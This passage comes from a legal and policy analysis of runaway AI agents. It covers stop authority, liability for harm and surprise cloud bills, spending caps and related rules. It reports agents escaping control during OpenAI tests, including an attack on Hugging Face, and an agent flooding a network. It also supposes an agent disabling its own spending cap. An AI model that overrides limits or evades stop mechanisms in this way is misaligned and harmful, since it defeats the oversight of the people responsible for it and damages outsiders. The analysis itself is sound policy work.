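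A provider can roughly calculate how sure it should be before it acts. Suppose an agent is spending $272 an hour, the DN42 rate, and stopping it now would prevent another 12 hours of spending, or about $3,260. If the activity is legitimate, suspending the whole account would cost the customer $50,000 in lost sales. Suspension then makes sense only if the provider is at least 94 percent sure that something is wrong. If the provider instead stops only the servers that one suspicious key started, and a mistake would cost the customer $500, it needs to be only 13 percent sure. Harm to outsiders would lower both thresholds.

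Under the usual contract terms, the provider bears little of either cost. Its main incentive to be careful is the risk of losing customers such as Railway.

### Who has the power to stop an agent

Perez argues that lawmakers treat stopping AI as an engineering problem, as if a system only needed a red button. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, but leaves open who may order a halt and on what evidence. Perez says a law on stopping has to settle four things:

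- what somebody can technically stop, how fast, and with what side effects
- who has the authority to stop it
- what evidence justifies a stop
- whose knowledge counts in that decision.

Older technologies differ in who can stop them and how. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. A chemical plant needs trained staff to shut it down in a set order, since an abrupt halt can cause an explosion. On a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers have to check it and coordinate the stop with other trains.

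AI agents combine these difficulties, and they may also work around attempts to stop them. Perez argues that the developer, the business using the agent and the cloud provider can each stop part of an agent's operation, but none can stop all of it, and no single body has the legal authority to do so. Perez wants a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where one is possible, a public emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud computing, and access for supervisors to the evidence they need. Because stops can fail, Perez also wants the law to require backups and plans for repairing the damage.

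Perez tested the theory on about 1,400 cases from a public database of AI incidents. Language models from two rival companies coded each case independently. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance documents. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none covered the whole process from halt to restart.

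The 80 percent figure probably overstates the problem, because an incident that somebody stops in its first minute rarely makes the news and so is less likely to enter the database. Perez also looked at why stops were missing where they were possible. Harms such as deepfakes and fraud mostly continued because nobody had clear authority to intervene, while for agents the missing piece was mostly the technical means to stop them. New legal powers would therefore do little for agents unless somebody also built the switches, so the duty to maintain them matters more than the emergency power.

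Cloud providers have more legal authority to act than Perez's survey of AI laws suggests, because their ordinary contracts already let them suspend customers for almost any serious harm. But outsiders have no way to make a provider use that right. The railway is a reasonable model. A victim could trigger a quick, limited measure, such as slowing a server's outgoing traffic, while the provider checks whether the complaint is true. If outsiders could stop servers outright, as anyone can stop an escalator, extortionists could threaten to shut servers down unless they were paid.

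Divided control hampered the response at Hugging Face. But on 27 June, before the break-in, one company had all the control it needed and misjudged the evidence. Perez recognises this kind of failure and compares it to aviation, where pilots must abandon an unstable landing approach but do so only about 3 percent of the time. A rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit addresses such failures more directly than a new public authority would.

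An emergency power over cloud companies would also let another body make a mistake like Google's with Railway. Perez acknowledges that the law must weigh stopping too much against stopping too little. A regulator also needs to know which company to give the order to. On 14 July, the day after Hugging Face cut off the intruder, an official with full legal powers could have closed the application on Modal, but nobody yet knew that the agents themselves were running at OpenAI.

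## Liability for harm to outsiders

People harmed by a runaway agent may want compensation. They have no contract with anyone involved, so they depend on general law, which differs between countries and has rarely been applied to AI agents.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to find out which services are running on a block of public internet addresses. The agent rents powerful servers and probes the addresses so fast that a small internet provider in the block goes offline and loses $500 an hour. The internet provider's owner reports the scan to the cloud provider at hour 2, and the cloud provider disconnects the servers at hour 30. The loss is $15,000, of which $14,000 arises after the report.

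### The operator

The owner's most obvious claim is negligence. The owner has to show that the operator owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. Running a scan with no rate limit looks careless, especially after a warning. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

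A bigger obstacle is that courts in the US and England usually don't award negligence damages for lost income alone, without injury or damage to property. In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses near a huge gas leak and refused to let them recover lost income. The same rule may bar a claim for an outage that costs $15,000 in revenue but breaks no equipment.

An older claim in American law, trespass to chattels, fits better. It covers interference with someone else's belongings. The operator must have intended the contact with the owner's machines, but need not have intended any harm. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim over mass emails because they hadn't damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked, as an outage clearly would. But if the operator asked only for a list of the owner's public web pages and the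 agent scanned the machines without being told to, the operator could deny intending the contact.

Computer-misuse law depends even more on intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has three offences that cover damage, which includes making a system unavailable:

- knowingly sending a program or command and so intentionally causing damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage
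- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness.

The scan in the example may fall outside all three offences. The operator meant to scan the network but not to disable it, which rules out intentional damage. The other two require unauthorised access, and a probe that only checks which services a public machine offers may not count as access. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia rejected a claim over a port scan, partly because the scan hadn't made the network unavailable.

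An agent that guesses a password and logs in has plainly gained access, but a court would still need to find a person who intended it. The operator's instructions would be the first evidence. "Get the data whatever it takes" would be stronger evidence of intent than "summarise their public pages". What the operator did after a warning also matters, because courts can treat someone as intending a result they know is practically certain. The DN42 volunteers explained that the agent's planned traffic would overwhelm their links. If the operator had read this and let the scan go ahead, it would have been much harder to call the outage an accident.

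Britain's Computer Misuse Act also covers recklessness. Someone who knows an act is unauthorised and takes an unreasonable risk of impairing a computer can commit an offence without intending the damage. This fits cases involving runaway agents better than the American rules do, but the prosecution still has to prove what the operator knew.

Perez notes that Executive Order 14,409, published in June 2026, directs the US Attorney General to prioritise enforcement against people who use AI to illegally access or damage computers. The order doesn't change the intent that prosecutors must prove.

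Victims can also sue under the US statute, usually only if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. The network in the example would reach that threshold at hour 10. Lost revenue from an outage and the reasonable cost of responding both count, but a hobby network that sells nothing might never reach it.

### An account holder who didn't set the task

An employer is normally liable for harm that employees negligently cause in their work, so a firm whose engineer launched the agent would probably be liable alongside the engineer. A firm usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it can be liable for its own, for example if it gave the contractor a key with no limits and ignored warnings. The clause that makes account holders responsible for all activity on their accounts is a promise to the cloud provider, and an outsider normally can't enforce it.

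Theft makes the claim harder to win. Similarly, many American courts refuse to make car owners who leave their keys in the ignition pay for a thief's crash, with exceptions when the theft and the danger were unusually foreseeable. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), some young men started a bulldozer that a contractor had left unlocked above a housing development in San Diego. They couldn't stop it, and it ran downhill into people's homes. The California Supreme Court held that the contractor could be liable, partly because a bulldozer in motion was so dangerous. An outsider could argue the same about a published key that lets anyone start hundreds of powerful servers, though a key limited to one small server would be closer to an ordinary car.

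### What notice changes for a US cloud provider

The cloud provider is the most attractive defendant, because it has money and the outsider can identify it from an IP address. But American law doesn't generally require a business to protect strangers from its customers, and two Supreme Court decisions make it hard to hold a provider liable for a customer's wrong merely because the provider knew about it.

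In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding the group by letting it use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the companies had done little more than fail to remove the group's users. The court left open the possibility that another source of law might impose a duty to act, or that a company might be liable if it helped more directly.

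*Cox v. Sony* was a copyright case. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox over 160,000 notices about subscribers who shared music illegally, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The companies won a billion-dollar verdict. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that Cox wasn't liable for contributing to the infringement, reversed the judgment and sent the case back to the appeals court. A provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

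Cox had banned infringement in its contracts, sent warnings, and suspended or terminated some accounts, as Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports. Cloud providers do much the same with abusive customers. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, thinks the ruling may also affect technology companies and generative AI services.

The ruling doesn't bind a court deciding a negligence or trespass claim over a scan. Its reasoning is still persuasive where an outsider tries to hold the provider responsible for the customer's wrongdoing, because *Taamneh* reached a similar result from general principles of tort law. But Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, supported only the outcome and argued that other forms of secondary liability remain possible, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications,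 Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by an association of intellectual-property lawyers. Under a separate 1982 rule in trademark law, a supplier can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows is infringing.

The network owner would therefore do better to sue over the provider's own carelessness. The provider owns the machines that sent the traffic, knew from hour 2 what they were doing, and could have disconnected them. Some American tort rules require an owner to control how others use their property if the owner is present. It is uncertain whether that duty extends to a company that rents out millions of servers. A court may worry that extending it would push providers to disconnect customers at the first complaint.

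The provider might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after the service is notified of the content, so a provider that ignores complaints about a customer's defamatory web page is generally still protected.

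A flood is different because the owner is complaining about the rate of the traffic, not its content. Meaningless data sent at the same rate would also have taken the network down. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed, because their claim concerned the product's design and not anything a user had published. By the same logic, Section 230 probably doesn't protect a provider that lets a flood continue. A separate clause does help a provider that stops one, because it protects good-faith blocking of objectionable material.

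### Hosting rules in the European Union

Notice matters more under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under Article 6, a hosting company isn't liable for information it stores for a customer as long as it doesn't know about illegal activity or content. For damages claims, it can also lose this protection if it knows of facts that make the illegality apparent. A company that learns of the problem keeps the protection if it acts quickly to remove the content or disable access to it, though the act sets no specific deadline.

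Article 16 requires every hosting company to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The report should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, such as a web address. A report gives the company actual knowledge if a diligent company could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. The company then has to make a timely, careful decision and tell the reporter the outcome.

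Under Article 17, a company must give a customer a clear statement of reasons if it removes content or suspends a service or account because the customer's information is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The statement must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and how to appeal. The company can send it when the restriction takes effect, so the duty needn't delay an urgent disconnection.

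These rules were written mainly for things people can look at, such as posts, listings and files, but the act defines illegal content broadly, as information that breaks the law in itself or in relation to an activity. A phishing page on a rented server clearly qualifies. The scanning program stored there might also qualify if the scan is illegal. The report could identify the server by its address and the time of the traffic. The scan's packets fit the definition less well, because the server sends them and doesn't store them for anyone to visit.

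The company could also rely on Article 4, which exempts businesses that merely transmit a customer's data, without choosing its recipients or changing it. A complaint doesn't end this exemption, although a court can still order the company to stop an infringement. A cloud provider both stores the program and carries its traffic, so the outcome depends largely on whether a court attributes the harm to the storage or the traffic. Article 6 is the more convincing choice when the complaint is about the server, because it covers illegal "activity" as well as content.

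If the company loses an exemption, the owner still needs a claim under national law to hold it liable. The table applies each rule to the example.

| Rule | Effect of the report at hour 2 | The provider's position until hour 30 |
|---|---|---|
| US aiding and abetting | Shows knowledge, which isn't enough | Not liable unless it actively helped |
| US negligence | Makes further harm foreseeable | Liable only if a court recognises a duty and allows damages for lost income |
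| US Section 230 | None where the law applies | Protected for content, probably not for a flood |
| EU hosting exemption | Can end it unless the provider acts quickly | Exposed to claims under national law |
| EU transmission exemption | None | Exempt from damages, but a court can order it to stop |

Even a provider that owes a duty gets time to check the complaint. If a court decided that a careful provider would have disconnected the servers by hour 8, the provider's share would cover the remaining 22 hours, or $11,000. Under AWS's published procedure, the servers could easily stay connected until hour 30, for example if staff take four hours to review the report and then give the customer 24 hours to answer. The provider could argue that this is normal practice, but a court can still find it too slow for a flood.

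The contractual limit on a provider's liability doesn't reduce the owner's claim, because the owner never agreed to it.

### Indemnity clauses

If the provider has to pay, it can try to pass the loss to its customer through an indemnity clause, in which the customer promises to cover the provider's losses from certain claims. As of 2025, AWS's clause covered losses and legal costs from outsiders' claims about a customer's use of the service. Google Cloud's clause was narrower but included claims arising from a customer's breach of Google's acceptable-use rules.

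Suppose the network owner wins $11,000 from the provider, which has spent $40,000 on lawyers. The account holder could owe the provider $51,000, far more than the network owner lost. The account holder could object that the provider's own delay caused the $11,000 loss. Many US courts won't make one party pay for the other's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it.

A customer's indemnity doesn't affect what the outsider can claim, and it is worth only as much as the customer can pay. The DN42 operator was already asking for donations, so a provider would have struggled to collect $51,000 from them.

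### The model provider

A model provider is further from the harm, since it normally doesn't choose the task or own the servers. An outsider could claim that the model was defective or that the provider ignored warnings. An outsider can't bring the first claim under the US computer-misuse statute, because it excludes civil suits over negligently designed software. A new EU directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, or loss of non-professional data, so a company can't use it to recover income lost in an outage.

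In the most prominent US case, the company being sued both built the model and set its task. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous, with safeguards deliberately removed, in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

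The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about how safely it tested its models. The state's other claim is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

The nuisance claim avoids the problem of intent. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, even though they hadn't meant to poison anyone. OpenAI's timeline helps the state because it shows that staff saw warning signs and interrupted the tests before the break-in.

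OpenAI can reply that the attack harmed particular companies, not the public. Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state describes a much wider pattern, saying OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other victims named in the complaint, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

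OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The safeguards may help OpenAI argue that there is no continuing nuisance for a court to stop.

California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, and to order restitution, the surrender of related profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting every misled customer separately would produce a far larger sum. Penalties go to public funds, and restitution returns money that OpenAI improperly obtained, so the suit wouldn't compensate Hugging Face for its repairs. An order changing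 OpenAI's practices could still protect other outsiders from future tests.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI was still at an early stage in late November, when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered Attorney General Rob Bonta's newsletter about it. Most of the state's statements remain allegations. A public-interest law nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in a California state court over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

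A win for California would do little to settle who is liable for the scan in the example, where a customer set the task and the model provider only answered calls. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes Bonta's statement that "the people who create and operate these machines" must accept responsibility. That statement covers both creators and operators, but OpenAI was both in California's case.

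Another suit tests how a warning affects a model provider's liability. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes the complaint of an anonymous woman who says that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. She says that she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account. She is suing for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other claims. If she wins, outsiders could argue that model providers must also act on reports about agents. But courts are more willing to require action when a known person faces violence than when a network may lose a day's income.

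### Outsiders who waste an agent's money

Outsiders can also be liable to the operator. The DN42 volunteers used a public chat channel to discuss wasting the operator's money, so the operator would have had evidence of their motives. Each volunteer's liability would depend on what they did.

Asking an agent to do pointless calculations is probably lawful. The agent had asked the volunteers for help, and they had no contract with its operator and no general duty to save the operator money. Running a tarpit on one's own server is also fairly safe legally, since nothing forces the agent to keep reading.

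Lying to the agent is riskier, because a person who lies to make someone act, and so causes a loss, can be liable for deceit. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Causes $6,531 AWS Bill by Attempting Unauthorized Network Scan* describes the volunteers as feeding the agent misleading information. They might object that they lied to no human, but the operator could reply that the agent's orders count as the operator's own, so lies to the agent should count too. England's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements made to a machine, so a dishonest lie told to an agent in order to cost its owner money could be a crime there, even if the liar gains nothing.

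Volunteers could also run up the bill directly by downloading from the agent's servers. At AWS's usual price of about $0.09 per gigabyte, one person downloading at 1 gigabit per second for a day would add about $970. If the downloads didn't slow the servers, US computer-misuse law might not apply, because a higher bill isn't "damage" under the statute. Telling the agent to start a hundred more servers would be legally riskier, because the volunteer would in effect be using the operator's credential, and a court could treat that as unauthorised access.

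Self-defence would be a weak excuse in most of these cases. Slowing an agent down may be reasonable while it is flooding a network and nobody else can stop it. But the DN42 maintainers could refuse the agent's request, and once they had, running up its bill protected nobody.

The operator would still struggle to recover much money. A court would have to separate the costs the volunteers added from the cost of the agent's repeated deployments, with no itemised bill to work from. It could also refuse to award losses that the operator could have avoided by checking on the agent sooner. The same rule could limit outsiders' claims, since a network owner who kept a harmful agent busy for fun would have trouble recovering losses from the extra hours.

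## Policy options for unattended spending

No country appears to have a law or pending bill that requires cloud providers to limit what an unattended agent can spend. Official guidance is general. For example, Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to restrict what an agent can reach and to have a person approve important actions such as payments. Lawmakers could copy older models from phone companies and banks, which have long dealt with charges that build up before the customer notices.

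### Caps that are on by default

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer Willison (2026) proposes that every service that charges by usage have a spending cap on by default. When spending reaches the cap, the service would stop and return errors. A customer could remove the cap by ticking a prominent box and accepting responsibility for later charges.

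Such a rule would bind the provider, and most customers would have to do nothing. That matters because nearly all the caps that providers introduced in 2026 are off by default, and the people most likely to lose money to a runaway agent are the least likely to look for a setting.

The main objection to a spending cap is that it can take a working business offline. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would rather see errors than a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That is a guess, and some customers, such as hospitals, would clearly rather get the bill.

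The opt-out also needs more protection than a checkbox, because an agent with full access to an account could tick the box if the cap got in the way of its task. The provider should require a code from a person's phone or some other proof that the agent can't supply. Making customers enter a new limit, rather than letting them remove the cap, would also help. Someone who expects to spend $300 could set a limit of $1,000, which leaves plenty of room but prevents an $80,000 loss.

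### Europe's limit on roaming bills

Since 2010, the European Union has had a default spending cap on mobile data used abroad. Travellers had been getting enormous bills for ordinary use, including a German customer who owed about €46,000 after downloading a television programme in France. EUbusiness described the cap as a safeguard against "bill shock" and said customers could change or decline it.

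The current European Union regulation, from 2022, works as follows:

1. The default limit is close to €50 a month before tax, and never above it. It applies to everyone who hasn't chosen another limit.
2. The phone company warns the customer at 80 percent of the limit.
3. At the limit, it sends a second message with the price of further data and instructions for continuing.
4. If the customer doesn't respond, the company must immediately stop both the service and the charges.
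5. Customers on the default limit who continue get another message at €100.

Customers can remove or restore the limit free of charge, and the company has one working day to make the change.

If the customer does not reply, spending therefore stops, whereas on an ordinary cloud account it continues. The rule covers charges as well as usage. BEREC, the body that brings together the EU's telecoms regulators, says in its *Retail Roaming Guidelines* (2026) that charging should stop at the limit even if the company keeps the connection open for a while to give the customer time to answer. BEREC suggests slowing the connection in the meantime.

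BEREC's *International Roaming compliance report* (2011) summarises 113 responses to a survey from September 2010, two months after the default limit took effect. Nearly all the phone companies had applied it on time, although a year earlier only a few had built any part of the system. Many also offered other limits, from €9 to €500, most of them higher than the default.

Some companies couldn't measure usage fast enough, so they covered the cost of usage above the limit themselves. One that served business customers and couldn't monitor usage in real time set a €250 limit and charged nothing for data beyond it. Another never cut customers off at €50, but stopped billing them and gradually slowed their connections. A cloud provider with slow billing data could likewise promise not to charge above the cap, and then decide for itself how much to invest in faster metering.

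The evidence that the limit reduced large bills is weaker than the evidence that companies obeyed it. BEREC's survey didn't measure bills. The European Commission's *Review of the roaming market* (2025) reports that most national regulators received fewer than 50 roaming complaints in 2023, and that even the largest countries had fewer than 300. But the EU abolished most roaming surcharges within its borders in 2017, which would have reduced complaints with or without a limit. The review also describes the earlier limit as opt-in, which conflicts with BEREC's account that it applied automatically from July 2010. Comparing bills from before and after that date would give much better evidence, but neither document does so.

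The phone companies' complaints are also relevant to the cloud. Many companies told BEREC that €50 was too low for businesses, which could lose important work when the data stopped. Italy's regulator set a separate limit of €150 for businesses. The phone companies also objected to applying the cap to SIM cards inside machines such as meters and alarms, because no one would be there to read and answer the warning.

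The current roaming regulation exempts machine-to-machine devices, whose unattended software is the closest mobile equivalent to a runaway agent. The exemption makes sense because an alarm that loses its connection could be dangerous. But it means the roaming limit shows how to protect a person who can answer a text message, and offers little guidance on workloads that run while everyone is asleep. A cloud rule could ask the account holder, rather than the device, whether to continue spending, and block only new purchases until the account holder answers.

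### A hobbyist and a hospital

Whether a default cap is worth having depends on how much it saves and how much damage it does when it stops legitimate work. Let p be the yearly chance of a runaway agent, and q the yearly chance that the cap cuts off something it shouldn't. The cap is worth having if

**p × (loss without the cap − loss with it) > q × cost of a wrongful cut-off**

The table applies this to a hobbyist, a hospital that caps its whole cloud account, and the same hospital if it caps only a separate account where all its agents run. The numbers are invented for illustration, except the hobbyist's loss, which is roughly the original DN42 bill.

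| | Hobbyist | Hospital, whole account | Hospital, agents' account only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a runaway agent in a year | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss without the cap | $6,500 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss with the cap | $500 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected saving per year | $60 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Chance of a wrongful cut-off in a year | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Cost of a wrongful cut-off | $20 | $2 million | $10,000 |
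| Expected cost of wrongful cut-offs | $2 | $40,000 | $2,000 |

The hobbyist gains $60 a year and loses $2. Even if the cap cut off the hobbyist's website once every ten years, the cap would be worthwhile as long as each outage cost less than $600.

The hospital that caps everything loses far more than it saves, even before counting harm to patients. To avoid a loss, it would have to keep the chance of a mistaken cut-off to 0.375 percent a year, or about once in 267 years. If it instead caps only a separate account for its agents, it gains a net $5,500, even though that cap is ten times as likely to trigger by mistake.

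A law that imposed the same spending cap on every cloud account would be a mistake. A default cap for new accounts and those with small bills would protect most of the people who need one. Larger customers could choose their own limits, ideally for each project. A hospital with a small new account might still fall under the default, so providers should ask at sign-up whether the account will run anything that people's safety depends on.

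### Prepayment and consent to higher limits

Prepayment is the simplest form of cap. The customer pays, say, $100 in advance, and the service stops when the money runs out. BEREC regards phone customers who buy a fixed amount of data for a fixed period as automatically protected, as long as the service then ends unless they expressly agree to buy more.

That condition matters because many services that sell prepaid credit also offer to top it up automatically. An agent can use up a $100 balance, trigger a $100 payment and repeat this all night. The guidelines that BEREC quoted in 2011 denied the exemption to phone packages that renewed automatically. A cloud rule should likewise deny it to automatic top-ups that have no monthly maximum.

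Prepayment also needs either fast metering or a provider willing to write off whatever the customer uses after the money runs out. Companies whose usage varies would have to tie up money or risk an outage, so prepayment suits students and experimenters better than online shops.

A narrower rule would forbid providers from raising a limit without the customer's consent. It would apply only to providers that raise limits automatically, as Google does with its Gemini tiers. Since 2010, Canada has similarly required banks to get cardholders' express consent before raising their credit limits.

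This rule would be a small burden. A growing business would have to approve an increase, and might be offline for an hour if nobody saw the request. The rule would have stopped the thefts in which a $250 limit rose toward $100,000 overnight, if the original limit worked as promised. It would not have helped the DN42 operator, who had no known limit for AWS to raise.

### A deadline for showing costs

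A regulator could instead require providers to show customers their costs within a fixed time, such as one hour, and leave customers to decide what to do. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect and former AWS employee, argued in a comment quoted by InfoQ that AWS should make billing at least "semi realtime". Such a rule would apply to every provider that bills by usage and make every alert, cap and anomaly detector work better.

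At $272 an hour, an agent spends $100 in about 22 minutes. If providers had an hour to send an alert set at $100, the agent would have spent about $370 by the deadline. The DN42 bill would have been a small fraction of what it was if the operator had been awake to respond. If the operator had slept for seven hours after the alert, the agent would have spent nearly $2,300.

The deadline could apply only to estimates, and the final invoice could stay as slow as it is now. Providers would object that faster figures are less accurate, but an estimate at list price is usually too high, so it would set off an alarm early.

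The spending limit in the EU's roaming regulation doesn't apply outside the EU if the foreign network won't let the phone company monitor usage in real time. The regulation then requires only a text message telling the traveller that there is no protection. If a cloud law had the same exception, a provider could escape the cap by keeping its billing slow.

### What the law on payment cards covers

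Payment-card law limits the customer's loss instead of the customer's spending. The table gives the main rules. The EU rules come from its 2015 payment services directive. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a regulation that would replace much of that directive.

| | US credit card | US debit card | EU payment card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's maximum loss before reporting a theft | $50 | $50 if reported within two business days of learning of it, then $500; no limit on transfers made more than 60 days after a statement showed the problem | €50, or everything in cases of gross negligence |
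| Loss after reporting | None | None | None, except for fraud by the customer |
| Business customers | Covered, but firms with ten or more cards can agree to other terms | Not covered | Can agree to other terms |

Because the bank bears most of the loss, it has a reason to look for suspicious payments and block them. It also has far better information than any cardholder, since it sees millions of payments. Both arguments apply to cloud providers, because a thief's burst of spending stands out in the provider's data long before the customer sees it.

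But these rules don't cover a customer's own agent. In US law, a credit-card payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. An operator who gives an agent a cloud key gives it authority to place orders. The debit-card rules likewise don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. EU law treats a payment as authorised if the customer consented to it in the agreed way.

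The rules also cover the card payment rather than the agent's order for servers. The agent never uses the card, and a refund from the bank wouldn't cancel the debt to AWS.

One part of the EU directive comes closer, giving customers eight weeks to request a refund of an authorised payment. The seller must have initiated the payment, the customer must not have agreed to an exact amount, and the amount must be more than the customer could reasonably have expected given earlier spending and the contract. A hobbyist in Madrid who normally pays AWS €15 a month and suddenly pays €6,000 has a plausible claim, though the bank might answer that anyone who gives an agent full access to a cloud account should expect large bills. Customers can claim the refund only from the bank, and businesses can waive the right by contract.

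The nearest American precedent involves purchases made by children. In 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused it of unfairly billing parents for purchases inside games. After a parent typed a password to approve one purchase, a child could buy more for 15 minutes without asking. A federal court ruled against Amazon over similar charges in 2016.

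These parents had handed over the device themselves, much as an operator hands an agent a key. The FTC complained that they hadn't given informed consent to the later charges. A cloud provider could reply that its contract and price list disclose everything, and that its customers are adults who chose to automate their purchases. The FTC's argument about consent would be stronger against a provider that raised a customer's limit from $250 to $100,000 without asking.

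### Sharing the loss

Lawmakers could extend the card rules so that the provider bears part of any runaway bill. British banks already have to share losses on one kind of authorised payment. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most people who were tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The scheme doesn't cover customers who just made a mistake, but it shows that a law can spread losses even when the customer approved the payment.

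A simple rule for the cloud would make the customer pay the first $500 of a bill and half of the rest. The DN42 operator would then have owed $3,516 of the $6,531 bill, more than the $1,894 that AWS reportedly accepted out of goodwill. The Mexican software firm with the $82,314 Gemini bill would have owed $41,407, which could still have bankrupted it.

A limit based on the customer's own spending history would protect small customers better. It could work like the roaming rule, except that a provider couldn't charge more than ten times a customer's usual monthly bill until the customer confirmed the spending. The firm normally spent $180 a month, so its bill would have stopped at $1,800 unless it approved more. A business with a sudden rush of customers could approve the extra charges with one click.

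It would also be easy to abuse. Someone could open an account, spend $10 in the first month, use $50,000 of servers to mine cryptocurrency and never confirm. Providers would respond with lower starting quotas and demands for deposits, which would burden honest newcomers. An honest customer might also become careless, or describe an expensive failed experiment as a runaway agent. Making the customer pay a meaningful share of the bill makes both less likely. So does requiring the customer to have revoked the agent's credential soon after the provider's first warning.

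When a provider waives a bill, it loses less than the customer gains. AWS's price for a server covers buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity, and running an otherwise idle server costs AWS little extra. This doesn't hold for scarce AI chips, which AWS could have rented to another customer, or for other companies' models, whose makers may still expect a share of the bill.

A rule could also share losses by making the provider bear nearly all charges incurred after an account holder asks for everything to stop, just as a bank bears nearly all losses after a cardholder reports a theft. This seems hard to object to, because by then only the provider can be sure of finding and stopping every resource. The rule would need an exception for services the customer asks to keep, such as data storage.

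The equivalent for outsiders would be to require providers to compensate them for harm that continues after a credible abuse report and a reasonable time to check it. That would settle much of the uncertainty about negligence in US law. But it would encourage false reports, so a provider should be able to meet its duty by slowing the suspicious traffic while it investigates.

### Identity checks on customers

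Banks have to verify who their customers are, and several governments and researchers have considered making cloud providers do the same. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule in January 2024 that would require American providers of rented computing to verify the identity of foreign customers. The providers would collect information such as names, physical addresses, payment sources and IP addresses.

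Under the proposal, providers would also have to report transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains. This reporting requirement came from a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks are based on an older order from the last days of his first term.

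The rule has never taken effect. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, also describes the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The US government has instead imposed similar checks case by case, as conditions of licences to export advanced chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Those conditions apply only to companies that need a licence, so they don't cover a hobbyist who rents five ordinary servers.

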